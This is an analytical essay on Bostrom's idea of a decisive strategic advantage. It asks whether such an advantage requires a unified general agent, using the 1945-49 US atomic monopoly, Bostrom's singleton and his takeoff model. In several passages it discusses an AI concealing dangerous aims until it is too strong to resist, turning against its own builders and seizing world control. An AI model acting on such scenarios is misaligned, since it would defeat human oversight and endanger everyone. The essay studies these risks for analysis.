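# Decisive strategic advantage, and whether it requires a single general agent

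## What the advantage is and what "one agent" could mean

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to let whoever has it take control of the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform human minds. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes him defining it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for "complete world domination". The definition leaves open whether the holder is a person, a company, a state, an alliance or an AI system.

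Some writers use the term for an AI that could take power from people, and others for a government that builds powerful AI before its rivals do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains why governments might race: advanced AI would yield new weapons and defences, and past a certain point the leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely. Advocates of such a race often use other terms. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, who quotes both, treats them as equivalent to Bostrom's term. Amodei's phrase, at least, seems weaker, since a state can be militarily stronger than every rival and still be unable to dictate to them.

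World domination is also a higher bar than the power to destroy. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require safety from all attacks, including future ones. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter condition, that the holder must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Nobody could fully verify that this condition is met, but it explains why today's large nuclear arsenals fall short. A state that can destroy its enemy, and would then suffer retaliation (a "second strike"), can deter the enemy but cannot give it orders.

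### A lead over whom, and when

Whether a weapon or machine is decisive depends on when it is used. According to the EA Forum entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An armoured division with unlimited fuel might have been enough in 1000, but many states have armoured divisions now and none of them dominates the world.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the same thought to AI, in reply to people who want their country to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Suppose today's best systems are at capability level 1. An AI at some later level N might be decisive against a rival still at level 1 but not against a rival at level N−1. Advocates of a race seem to imagine that the leader at level N would dominate both, but progress may be smoother than that.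 *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that if the United States or China got to superintelligence a week before the other, this would not automatically bring supremacy, because "the gap in capabilities is what counts". So however impressive an AI system is, we can't establish that its owner has the advantage without knowing what everyone else has.

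Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on who holds it. Mateusz notes that an AI might be decisive only in combination with things a superpower already has, in which case the same AI would not be enough for Somalia. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on possible routes to world domination, gives the example of a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which might serve a terrorist group but is not an option for a democratic government.

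### Having it, using it, keeping what it wins

The bioweapon example mixes the question of whether an actor could take over with the question of whether it would. Whether the actor could keep control afterwards is a third question. Many arguments about decisive strategic advantage go wrong by treating evidence about one of these questions as evidence about another.

An agent has a decisive strategic advantage if it could take over if it tried. *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, an essay by a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies this to AI by arguing that once a system could take over, human safety depends on what it chooses to do rather than on what it can do. The essay also acknowledges that ability comes in degrees. An attempt has some probability of success, so there may be no particular day when an AI gains the advantage, only successive systems with better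 odds. The same must be true of a government, which would act on an estimate of its chances and could be wrong.

Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines the two, arguing that a plan its owner would never carry out, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage. The post's working definition therefore requires both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology while the holder continues its own development. This version is probably more useful for predicting what a particular government will do next year. However, it doesn't distinguish a state that has the power but lacks the will from a state that has neither, even though the will can change at the next election.

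Mateusz's historical cases show how easily being much stronger is confused with being able to dominate. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in his judgement it failed in all three to get the political outcome it wanted. He adds North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, somewhere between tens and hundreds of people with stone-age tools, have met every attempt at contact with violence. If a gap that wide does not let industrial states impose their will by morally acceptable means, he argues, an AI would have to provide an even wider one. The wars are good evidence for the distinction. The island is weaker evidence, because a modern navy could seize it quickly if its government were prepared to kill the inhabitants. Governments lack a motive and a tolerance for the killing, and Mateusz himself allows that having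 nothing to gain there plays a part.

Keeping control means that no rival can later undo the result. Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, and that surveillance and similar technologies might then make the arrangement permanent. A passage quoted in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) describes the leader turning its lead into "permanent control by disabling the competing projects".

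A very limited set of tools might be enough to win control but not to hold it, because disabling rivals once is a different task from policing them for decades. A weapon that destroyed every hostile missile in an afternoon would not detect a laboratory that started work the following spring, or govern anyone.

### Four claims inside "unified general agent"

In many accounts of AI takeover, the holder of the advantage is one AI that is better than people at everything that matters and intends to win. Such an AI is usually called a unified general agent, meaning a decision-maker with a single set of goals that plans competently across all important domains. The phrase contains four separate claims about what a holder must be like, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

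**One holder.** On this claim, a single decision-maker must have the advantage. The alternative is a coalition, in which several people or institutions agree to act together but keep their separate interests. For example, tenants might jointly withhold their rent until the landlord repairs the heating. Each could still settle privately, and the landlord hopes some will. States also form coalitions, and *The Polarity Problem* notes that small states often gain influence this way.

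Bostrom's singleton need not be tightly unified. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world whose inhabitants pursue quite different goals under common rules. According to the EA Forum entry on singletons, humanity need only "behave roughly like a coherent agent" to be one. Mateusz similarly thinks the United States needs enough internal cooperation to pursue the goal consistently, but not perfect unity. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* goes further and counts the joint leadership of a treaty organisation as one agent, provided that the treaty imposes severe penalties on defectors.

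*On first critical tries in AI alignment* points out that nobody alive could take over the world without other people's cooperation, so if "one holder" means one mind, no human could qualify. If it means any group that manages to act together, every group that succeeded would qualify, and the claim that the advantage requires one holder would be true almost by definition. The question worth testing, which falls between these two readings, is whether people with separate interests could keep cooperating while they seized control and then while they divided the gains.

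**General competence.** On this reading, the holder must surpass others in every domain that matters, such as weapons, persuasion, economics and intelligence work. The opposite is a narrow tool, a system that far exceeds humans at one kind of task but doesn't set goals or make plans outside it. A chess engine, for example, beats every human player but will never decide to enter a tournament.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, his sixth chapter holds that skills "strong in only a few narrow areas" could be enough for a wise singleton, one that is patient and alert to existential risks, to take over much of the accessible universe. This does not show that narrow skills are enough for a decisive strategic advantage, because a singleton in this usage has no opponents, and the difficulty of gaining such an advantage lies almost entirely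 in overcoming resistance. Sotala's argument in *Disjunctive scenarios of catastrophic AI risk* is more relevant. He holds that capabilities sufficient for a catastrophe could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence, though a catastrophe is a lower bar than world domination.

It is also unclear whose competence is at issue. A group of people with narrow tools still has general abilities, because its members can plan, negotiate, improvise and change their minds about anything at the ordinary human level. So the open question is whether the holder's *superhuman* abilities must be general, or whether general human ability plus superhuman ability in a few areas would be enough.

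**Machine planning.** Even if the holder needs excellent plans across every domain, people might make them. Bostrom's 2005 essay does not assume that a machine does the planning. It mentions a state, an elite group or an individual who obtains a decisive technological advantage, and gives molecular nanotechnology as an example alongside superintelligence. Nanotechnology does not make plans, so someone else would have to make them.

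After losing to a computer, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a human and a machine play as a team. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the humans at first handled strategy and the computers handled tactics. As the engines improved, the human's job shrank towards checking that the recommended moves fitted the broader plan.

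A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another instalment of the reading group, reported a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older engine rated about 3050, lost by 3.5 to 0.5 to a newer engine rated 3290 that played alone. On the standard rating formula, a gap of 240 points predicts about 80% of the points for the stronger side, or 3.2 out of 4, so the result is roughly what we would expect if the grandmaster had added nothing. Four games are far too few to prove that, and war and politics differ from chess because their rules are not fixed and much of the information is hidden. Still, the match illustrates how machine planning might become necessary, since people could direct their tools well and still lose to an opponent whose machines planned without human input.

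**Settled will.** The last claim is that the holder is determined to use the advantage. The definition does not imply this, because a holder can have the advantage without using it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017) reconstructs the central argument of Bostrom's book and likewise gives ability and goals separate premises. One is that a superintelligence would have the means to control all resources on Earth, including humans. Another is that cognitive ability does not determine what a mind wants, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.

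People and machines seem most likely to differ in their willingness to use such an advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* doubts that any AI is certain to gain a large enough lead, but accepts Bostrom's view that the things that restrain human organisations would restrain an AI less. One of these is dislike of all-or-nothing bets. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* notes that people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that an artificial system need not be. These are only tendencies. Some dictators have gambled whole countries, and an AI with modest or cautious goals might never try to take over. Outsiders also can't easily tell what an AI intends. Bostrom expects that an AI with dangerous aims could hide them until it was too strong to resist, though human conspirators have the same reason to hide theirs.

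### Why the answer matters

If a decisive strategic advantage required a unified general agent, developers could avoid the danger fairly cleanly by building systems that excel at protein design or code-checking and never building one that forms its own plans across domains. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* mentions this option and sets it aside only on the expectation that people will build many AI agents anyway. On that view, developers know how to avoid the danger technically, and the hard part is getting them to refrain from building such agents.

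If people with narrow tools could also hold a decisive strategic advantage, keeping AI narrow would remove the risk that a machine takes over on its own account, but not the risk that a government, a company or a small group does so with the machine's help. Laboratories would then need to guard against their own staff and owners as well as their models, and a treaty that banned only general agents would achieve only part of its purpose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom illustrates how dangerous tools in human hands could be with home biology kits that let almost anyone with basic training kill millions, and military technologies that reward whoever strikes first. The kits would cause mass death without giving anyone control of the world, so they don't show that people with narrow tools could hold a decisive strategic advantage, though a first-strike weapon comes closer to showing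 it.

The question also matters to states that want the advantage for themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that very advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so a government that relied on it to dominate others might be following a fundamentally flawed strategy. It also asks which uses of AI could bring strategic advantages with less risk of extinction. If narrow tools can be decisive, a cautious government could use them for this purpose, and its rivals would have a new reason to fear it.

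## 1945 to 1949: the United States with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after August 1945. Bostrom and other writers on decisive strategic advantage return to those years because they resemble what these writers expect of advanced AI. One government was far ahead in a powerful technology and knew that its lead would not last. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls this period a close analogue of being first to superintelligence.

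The bomb was a narrow tool that could destroy a city and do nothing else, and people had to make every decision about its use. If the American lead was decisive, then a human government with one unmatched technology has already held a decisive strategic advantage, and the concept can't require a single general agent. If the lead was not decisive, it matters whether the government needed better planning or just more bombs.

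### Bombs and bombers

In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put American nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained in a speech that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) reprints a passage in which he said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The government kept the total for that year secret until 1993, when the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gave it as 170. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published higher figures in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*.

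| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Weapons, NRDC | Total yield in megatons, Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The official figures are probably the better guide, since they come from the government's own records, although the department warned that it might revise them. On either count the arsenal was very small until 1948. The early totals also overstate how many bombs were ready to drop. In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

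Long-range missiles did not exist yet, so bombers had to carry the weapons, and planners expected them to fly from bases abroad. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes Pincher, the first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union, drafted by staff officers in 1946. The Air Force would open an atomic offensive at once from Britain, Egypt and India, and the Navy would keep the sea routes to those bases open. Meanwhile the country would mobilise for an invasion, which the planners hoped the bombing might make unnecessary. The distances were a problem for bombers, and in 1947 a writer in a military journal proposed sending crews on one-way missions over the Soviet Union.

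### What the Harmon committee expected

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what the planned atomic attack would achieve. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. In May 1949 the committee reported on the opening phase of the then-current war plan, Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 target areas in about 30 days.

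In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed that crews would put every allotted bomb on target. The committee's instructions excluded the chances of delivery, which the Joint Chiefs were studying separately. Its figures therefore describe a fully successful offensive. They are also somewhat hypothetical, because at the end of 1948, while the committee was at work, the United States had 50 bombs by the official count, fewer than one for each target area.

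Even on this assumption, the committee expected the offensive to cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 percent, and thought the Soviet Union could eventually replace what it lost. Oil refining would be hit hardest, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties in cities with 28 million inhabitants. The attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its hold on the population. The committee thought most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof that official propaganda about foreign powers was right, and would fight harder.

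The bombs would not stop Soviet forces from advancing quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though lack of fuel and equipment would slow them as the war went on. The intelligence estimate that the committee used listed the places from which Western aircraft could strike among the Soviet Union's first objectives, so the advance would also threaten the bombers' bases.

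The officers still called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort. They described the advantages of early use as "transcending" and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. They also expected the bombing to cause a psychological crisis inside the Soviet Union, which the Allies could exploit if they followed up quickly with ground forces and propaganda.

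The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions but treated the predictions about morale as informed opinion. That seems right, because those predictions rested on history books and interviews, whereas the estimates of damage to refineries rested on maps and lists of known plants. The committee considered only the first month or so of a war started by Soviet aggression. Its findings are good evidence that the available bombs would not have won such a war quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether the United States and its allies would have won in the end, or how Stalin would have answered an ultimatum in peacetime.

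### Who planned across domains

According to Harmon and colleagues, the air offensive was only one part of the military, psychological, political and economic operations needed to defeat the Soviet Union. Atomic bombs gave the United States a unique tool for that part, but it had only ordinary human means for the rest. Committees of officers from three services did the planning in separate compartments, with help from the Central Intelligence Agency. The intelligence committee that estimated the course of Soviet campaigns had no information about the timing, scale or likely effect of American atomic attacks, so it left the attacks out of its estimate.

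The planners did not fully agree on what the bomb was for. Gentile shows that in October 1945 the Joint Chiefs gave about equal weight to destroying industry and to breaking morale by terror. Later plans concentrated on industry. The planners working on Crankshaft, a 1948 plan, considered switching to massive attacks on the population but backed away because they did not understand how killing civilians would affect a people's will to fight. In the same period, the planners gave up the idea of withdrawing from continental Europe and decided to try to hold the Rhine, partly to keep friendly European governments on their side.

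American power in these years therefore depended on a coalition. The United States owned the bombs but needed bases that belonged to other countries or lay in territory they controlled, and allied governments did not want to be abandoned to the Soviet army. A single planner with access to every secret would have avoided the gap in the intelligence estimate and perhaps settled the argument about targets sooner, but better planning alone would probably not have given the United States more than the 50 bombs in its stockpile.

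### Was the lead decisive?

The best argument that the American monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage is that the United States could destroy a Soviet city and no country could retaliate in kind. In the comments on KatjaGrace's reading-group post, JoshuaFox argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and then quickly building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Grace thought this plausible for the country as a whole, but doubted that any small group within it could have done the same.

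The production record counts against the plan. According to official figures, the United States built seven weapons in 1946 and four in 1947. A government at war would presumably have built them faster, but it would have needed several times that output to sustain an attack on the scale that the Harmon committee later judged insufficient.

Another commenter, Lumifer, pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion in 1941 and 1942. He argued that losing a few cities would not have crippled it and might have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. He added that Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns were fairly good by 1945 and would have stopped some bombers. He admitted that nobody can test claims about a war that didn't happen. The Soviet Union was also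 more exhausted in 1946 than in 1941, but his conclusion about Europe closely matches what the Harmon committee found with far better information.

However, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes that a holder need not conquer its rival, only halt the rival's technological development. For the United States, that might have meant destroying the Soviet atomic programme and attacking again whenever it revived. This seems to have been the most promising route because it required fewer bombs than conquest. But it also required knowing where the laboratories and reactors were and how far they had got, and American surprise at the Soviet test in 1949 suggests that knowledge of the programme was poor.

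The Soviet government did not act as though the United States could dictate to it. Although it had no atomic weapons, it cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948 and kept them closed for almost a year. The Americans and British supplied the city by air and did not use the bomb. The evidence suggests that the United States had a large military advantage that fell well short of a decisive one, at least until 1949. The shortfall had more to do with the number of bombs, their delivery and the lack of an army that could occupy the Soviet Union than with the quality of planning.

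### The Baruch Plan

American leaders also tried to turn the monopoly into a permanent arrangement by agreement. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, proposed at the United Nations that an international agency take control of atomic energy. According to Dialogue Review, the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters, so that a country that broke the rules could not block its own punishment.

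The Soviet Union objected to being outvoted. Most members of the Council were aligned with the United States, and Stalin recognised that an agency without vetoes would in practice serve American interests. The United States also wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Neither trusted the other enough to move first, and the plan collapsed.

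Dialogue Review, which summarises Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives this route a fair chance of success. That seems too generous, because the Soviet Union had little reason to accept a system that would have made its inferiority permanent when it could refuse without immediate consequences and keep building its own bomb. Truman had expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react to the bombing of Japan, which Stalin saw as a move against the Soviet Union. If so, the display of power that was supposed to strengthen the United States' bargaining position also made the Soviet Union less willing to negotiate.

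### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic device in August 1949, and the United States discovered this in September. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, American experts had expected a Soviet bomb no earlier than 1952, and probably later. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, for a time preferred to believe that a laboratory accident had caused the radioactivity found in air samples, but Truman accepted that the monopoly was over.

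A government that wants to exploit a temporary lead has to know roughly how long the lead will last, and the United States was wrong about this by at least three years. Spies were part of the reason. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that leaked information guided the Soviet programme.

The American advantage continued after the monopoly ended. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling weapons into harbours on merchant ships. By 1953 the American stockpile had grown to 1,169 weapons, almost seven times the total for 1949. The United States was therefore further ahead in its ability to use the bomb after the monopoly than during it. The argument about whether to strike was also most public in these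 later years.

### The argument for striking first

A preventive war is an attack on a rival that is not about to attack but may become dangerous later. Preemption means striking when the other side is visibly preparing its own strike. General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force from 1948 to 1957, argued for preemption, according to the summary of *Winning armageddon*, a book on his command. Preventive war had supporters on both the left and the right. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a socialist who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, supported it at times, and so did the right-wing mathematician John von Neumann.

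Several senior officers agreed, and Gentile describes how close the idea came to becoming official policy. In December 1947 a board led by Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported on the atomic tests at Bikini. It argued that offence would be the only generally effective defence in atomic war, and that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant harm. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with these paragraphs in brackets, because they regarded the choice as the president's. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal added a letter about legislation that would redefine aggression and oblige the president, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

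Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned him. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the chief of staff of the Air Force removed him.

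Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was stronger than most scholars have realised. In a 2012 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his book *The Cold War and After* (*Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), Richard Betts and Jost Dülffer reply that he overstates it. The evidence in Gentile's article partly supports Trachtenberg, since it shows that the idea had advocates at the top of the armed services and in the cabinet. It does not show that a president ever came near to ordering such a war.

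Several things held the government back. Gentile emphasises the uncertainty about what would justify an attack and the belief that America does not strike first. Truman later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", though Gentile warns that Truman was reading a later policy of deterrence back into years when planners were thinking about how to win. Dialogue Review adds the human toll of bombing some twenty Soviet cities and the risks that the public would not support the attack and that part of any coalition behind it would turn against it.

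Dialogue Review concludes that distinctively human considerations stopped the United States from exploiting its monopoly. The case is weaker evidence for this than it appears. If the Harmon committee was right, a first strike in those years would have killed millions and left the Soviet army free to march west, so even a government with no scruples might have decided against it.

The early 1950s are a somewhat better test because the arsenal was much larger by then, although the Soviet Union was also acquiring bombs. Dean Acheson, Truman's Secretary of State, might have wanted a much tougher line once the country had the means for it. But the rearmament that began in late 1950 took about two years to change the balance, and by then Truman's administration was about to leave office. Eisenhower, his successor, balked at the number of people a war with the Soviet Union would kill, and by the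 end of 1954 his government had settled on an essentially defensive strategy.

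## 2002 to 2014: Bostrom's singleton and his definition

Advocates of preventive war wanted the United States to use its lead to stop rivals from getting the bomb. In 2002 Bostrom published informal remarks that named the general form of this outcome a "singleton", and in 2005 he wrote them up as a short note. He first defined decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* in 2014, where it is one way a singleton could form.

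### Two powers and a loose sense of "agency"

Bostrom says the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Because a singleton needs that control, a monopoly on dangerous technology is not enough to make one. If the United States had bombed every foreign nuclear programme as it appeared but left other governments to set their own taxes and borders, it might have been supreme without being a singleton.

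Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". His examples include a democratic world republic, but the "single agency" could also form without anyone taking power. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would count as the agency. A moral code might also count. Suppose that a code required its followers to favour other followers, and that enough people adopted it and could detect and punish cheats. Everyone else would then have a selfish reason to join, and a sufficiently detailed code could end up coordinating the whole world.

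According to Bostrom, these cases can all solve global coordination problems, such as preventing arms races. Something can do this without being very unified. A moral code, for example, has no plans or headquarters. It is also hard to see how a moral code could hold a decisive strategic advantage, since it can spread without anyone being ahead of anyone else. The advantage is a relation between a holder and everyone else, whereas a singleton is a way of organising the world. So a singleton's loose organisation does not show that the holder of an advantage can be loosely organised too.

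Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend seems to be weak evidence for a final step to a singleton, because the number of sovereign states has grown since 1945. He also warned that a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, because other states can overtake or invade a bad state and its people can sometimes leave.

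### The 2014 definition and its subject

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one machine intelligence project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the project. The EA Forum entry later replaced the project with "an agent", which makes the holder of the advantage sound more like a single mind.

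A project, in Bostrom's usage, includes people. He measures its size by how many people's desires control the design of the system, not by its budget or headcount. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. But the American military controlled the technical experts, the government directed the military, and the government was ultimately accountable to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults, though few of those voters knew the project existed. If a project like this held a decisive strategic advantage, the holder would be nothing like a single mind.

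The rest of the definition is similarly permissive. "Other advantages" can include money, territory, allies and an army, and the words "sufficient to enable" require ability but not intent. Bostrom does not say what counts as complete domination or how long it must last.

In chapter 6, Bostrom first says that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He then says that the power lies more immediately in the system itself, which might assert itself against the project as well as the rest of the world. From there on he mostly discusses a superintelligence that has the advantage, with its builders as its first opponents. Readers who know the term only from discussions of AI takeover usually know this later version.

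### How one project could get far enough ahead

Bostrom's case for a single leader depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In chapter 4 he expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. At what he calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and each gain then increases the effort available for the next one.

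He illustrates this with a simple model in which the system doubles in ability every 18 months before the crossover and becomes easier to improve as it grows. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Under the same formula, if a rival follows exactly the same path three months behind, the leader is only about 12% ahead when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader's ability has grown a thousandfold, the rival has reached only about eight times the crossover level, so the leader is more than a hundred times as capable.

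If recalcitrance stayed constant instead, both projects would grow exponentially once they were improving themselves, and the ratio between them would never change. The gap therefore widens explosively only if improvement gets easier as the system gets better. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect this around the human level. For example, a system that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries, and its owners could buy more computers to run it on. But he has no measurements, and he acknowledges that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is poorly understood.

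To estimate how far apart projects are likely to be, he looks at six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, 4 with satellites, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 1 with human spaceflight. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff, which he describes in this chapter as taking hours, days or weeks, and shorter than a slow one, which takes many years or decades. He concludes that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and that several would probably go through a slow one together.

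A takeoff of intermediate length might or might not give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year, with the crossover at nine months, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader would become strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reached the crossover. In Bostrom's view, that would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlapped.

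Followers can usually narrow such gaps by copying leaders. Bostrom replies that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them, and that a leader might stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. He also thinks an AI would keep its lead more easily than a human organisation. Large organisations suffer from bureaucracy, disloyalty and employees whom rivals can bribe or hire away, whereas the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. A unified AI would therefore be more likely to get far ahead, but a human organisation could still do so with a large enough initial lead.

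Several early readers doubted that any project would pull so far ahead. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review, collects three of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks through many separate modules, so a project could not improve it all at once in one place. Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds up its progress, which casts doubt on the link between effort and growth. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit intelligence, in which case computers might end up about as clever as people with much faster access to knowledge. Hanson's objection seems the most relevant here, because it implies that superhuman abilities would appear in many places under different owners.

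Commenters on KatjaGrace's post about chapter 5 disagreed about how large a jump in productivity would be necessary. One of them, diegocaleiro, rejected the idea that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise. He argued that a project would not have to outproduce everyone if it could take control of something smaller, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the world economy grew. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

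Christiano thought theft less likely than the reverse, in which a government seizes the assets of a company that has become too productive. He accepted that very fast growth in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. His point about confiscation suggests that states are more likely than companies to hold such an advantage, since a company that built the decisive system might soon lose it to its own government.

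### Who would control the project

Bostrom expected governments to take over any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, if they noticed it in time. They might also acquire foreign projects by theft, bribery or force, or destroy them. He took seriously the possibility that governments would fail to notice, because AI research needed no more than a personal computer and an ordinary software company could hide it. He could not rule out a small group or a lone hacker succeeding. That possibility depended on the final step being a matter of insight, and it looks much less likely for systems that need large data centres to train.

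Several countries could also run a project together. Scientific collaborations such as the Large Hadron Collider show that this is possible, but their main purpose was to share costs, and their results could not have won a war. Bostrom illustrates how mistrust can get in the way with the 1986 summit in Reykjavík, where Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom concludes that states may need a close and trusting relationship before they can cooperate on anything so important.

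*Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's instalment on his discussion of collaboration in chapter 14, includes the counterintuitive point that if one project is likely to win outright, rivals who refuse to cooperate beforehand may still end up in a highly coordinated world, because the winner will impose coordination on them. Cooperation beforehand might make a singleton less likely. The chapter also suggests that people may find it easier than expected to agree on sharing the gains, since most of them would value a second galaxy much less than the first. An alliance of states could therefore hold the advantage jointly, but only if its members did not defect before they had it.

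### Why people might not use the advantage

Bostrom next asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. His historical example is the American atomic monopoly, when he says the United States may have had, or been able to get, a "decisive military advantage". He gives five kinds of reason a human organisation might hold back, and argues that each would restrain a superintelligent agent less.

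**Limited appetite.** Bostrom notes that most people would not stake all their wealth on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. People and governments value additional resources less the more they already have. An AI might instead have what Bostrom calls an "unbounded aggregative utility function", which values each new unit as highly as the last, without limit. Because both bets are roughly fair, such an agent would be about indifferent to them as stated, but it would accept slightly better odds that most people would still refuse. Dialogue Review misstates the second example as a state that risks everything to expand by 10%, which would be a terrible bet for anyone.

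People often follow rules other than maximising. They stop when an outcome is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the consequences, or act as they think their role requires. Truman's remark that war prevents nothing except peace is an example of such a rule. Bostrom argues that an artificial agent need not have any of these rules. Its designers might still give it some, so his claim is about what is possible, not about how likely a particular AI is to lack them.

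Revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, even when they take power. That uncertainty discourages people from doing something irreversible and without precedent. A superintelligence might predict the outcome better and have less reason to hesitate.

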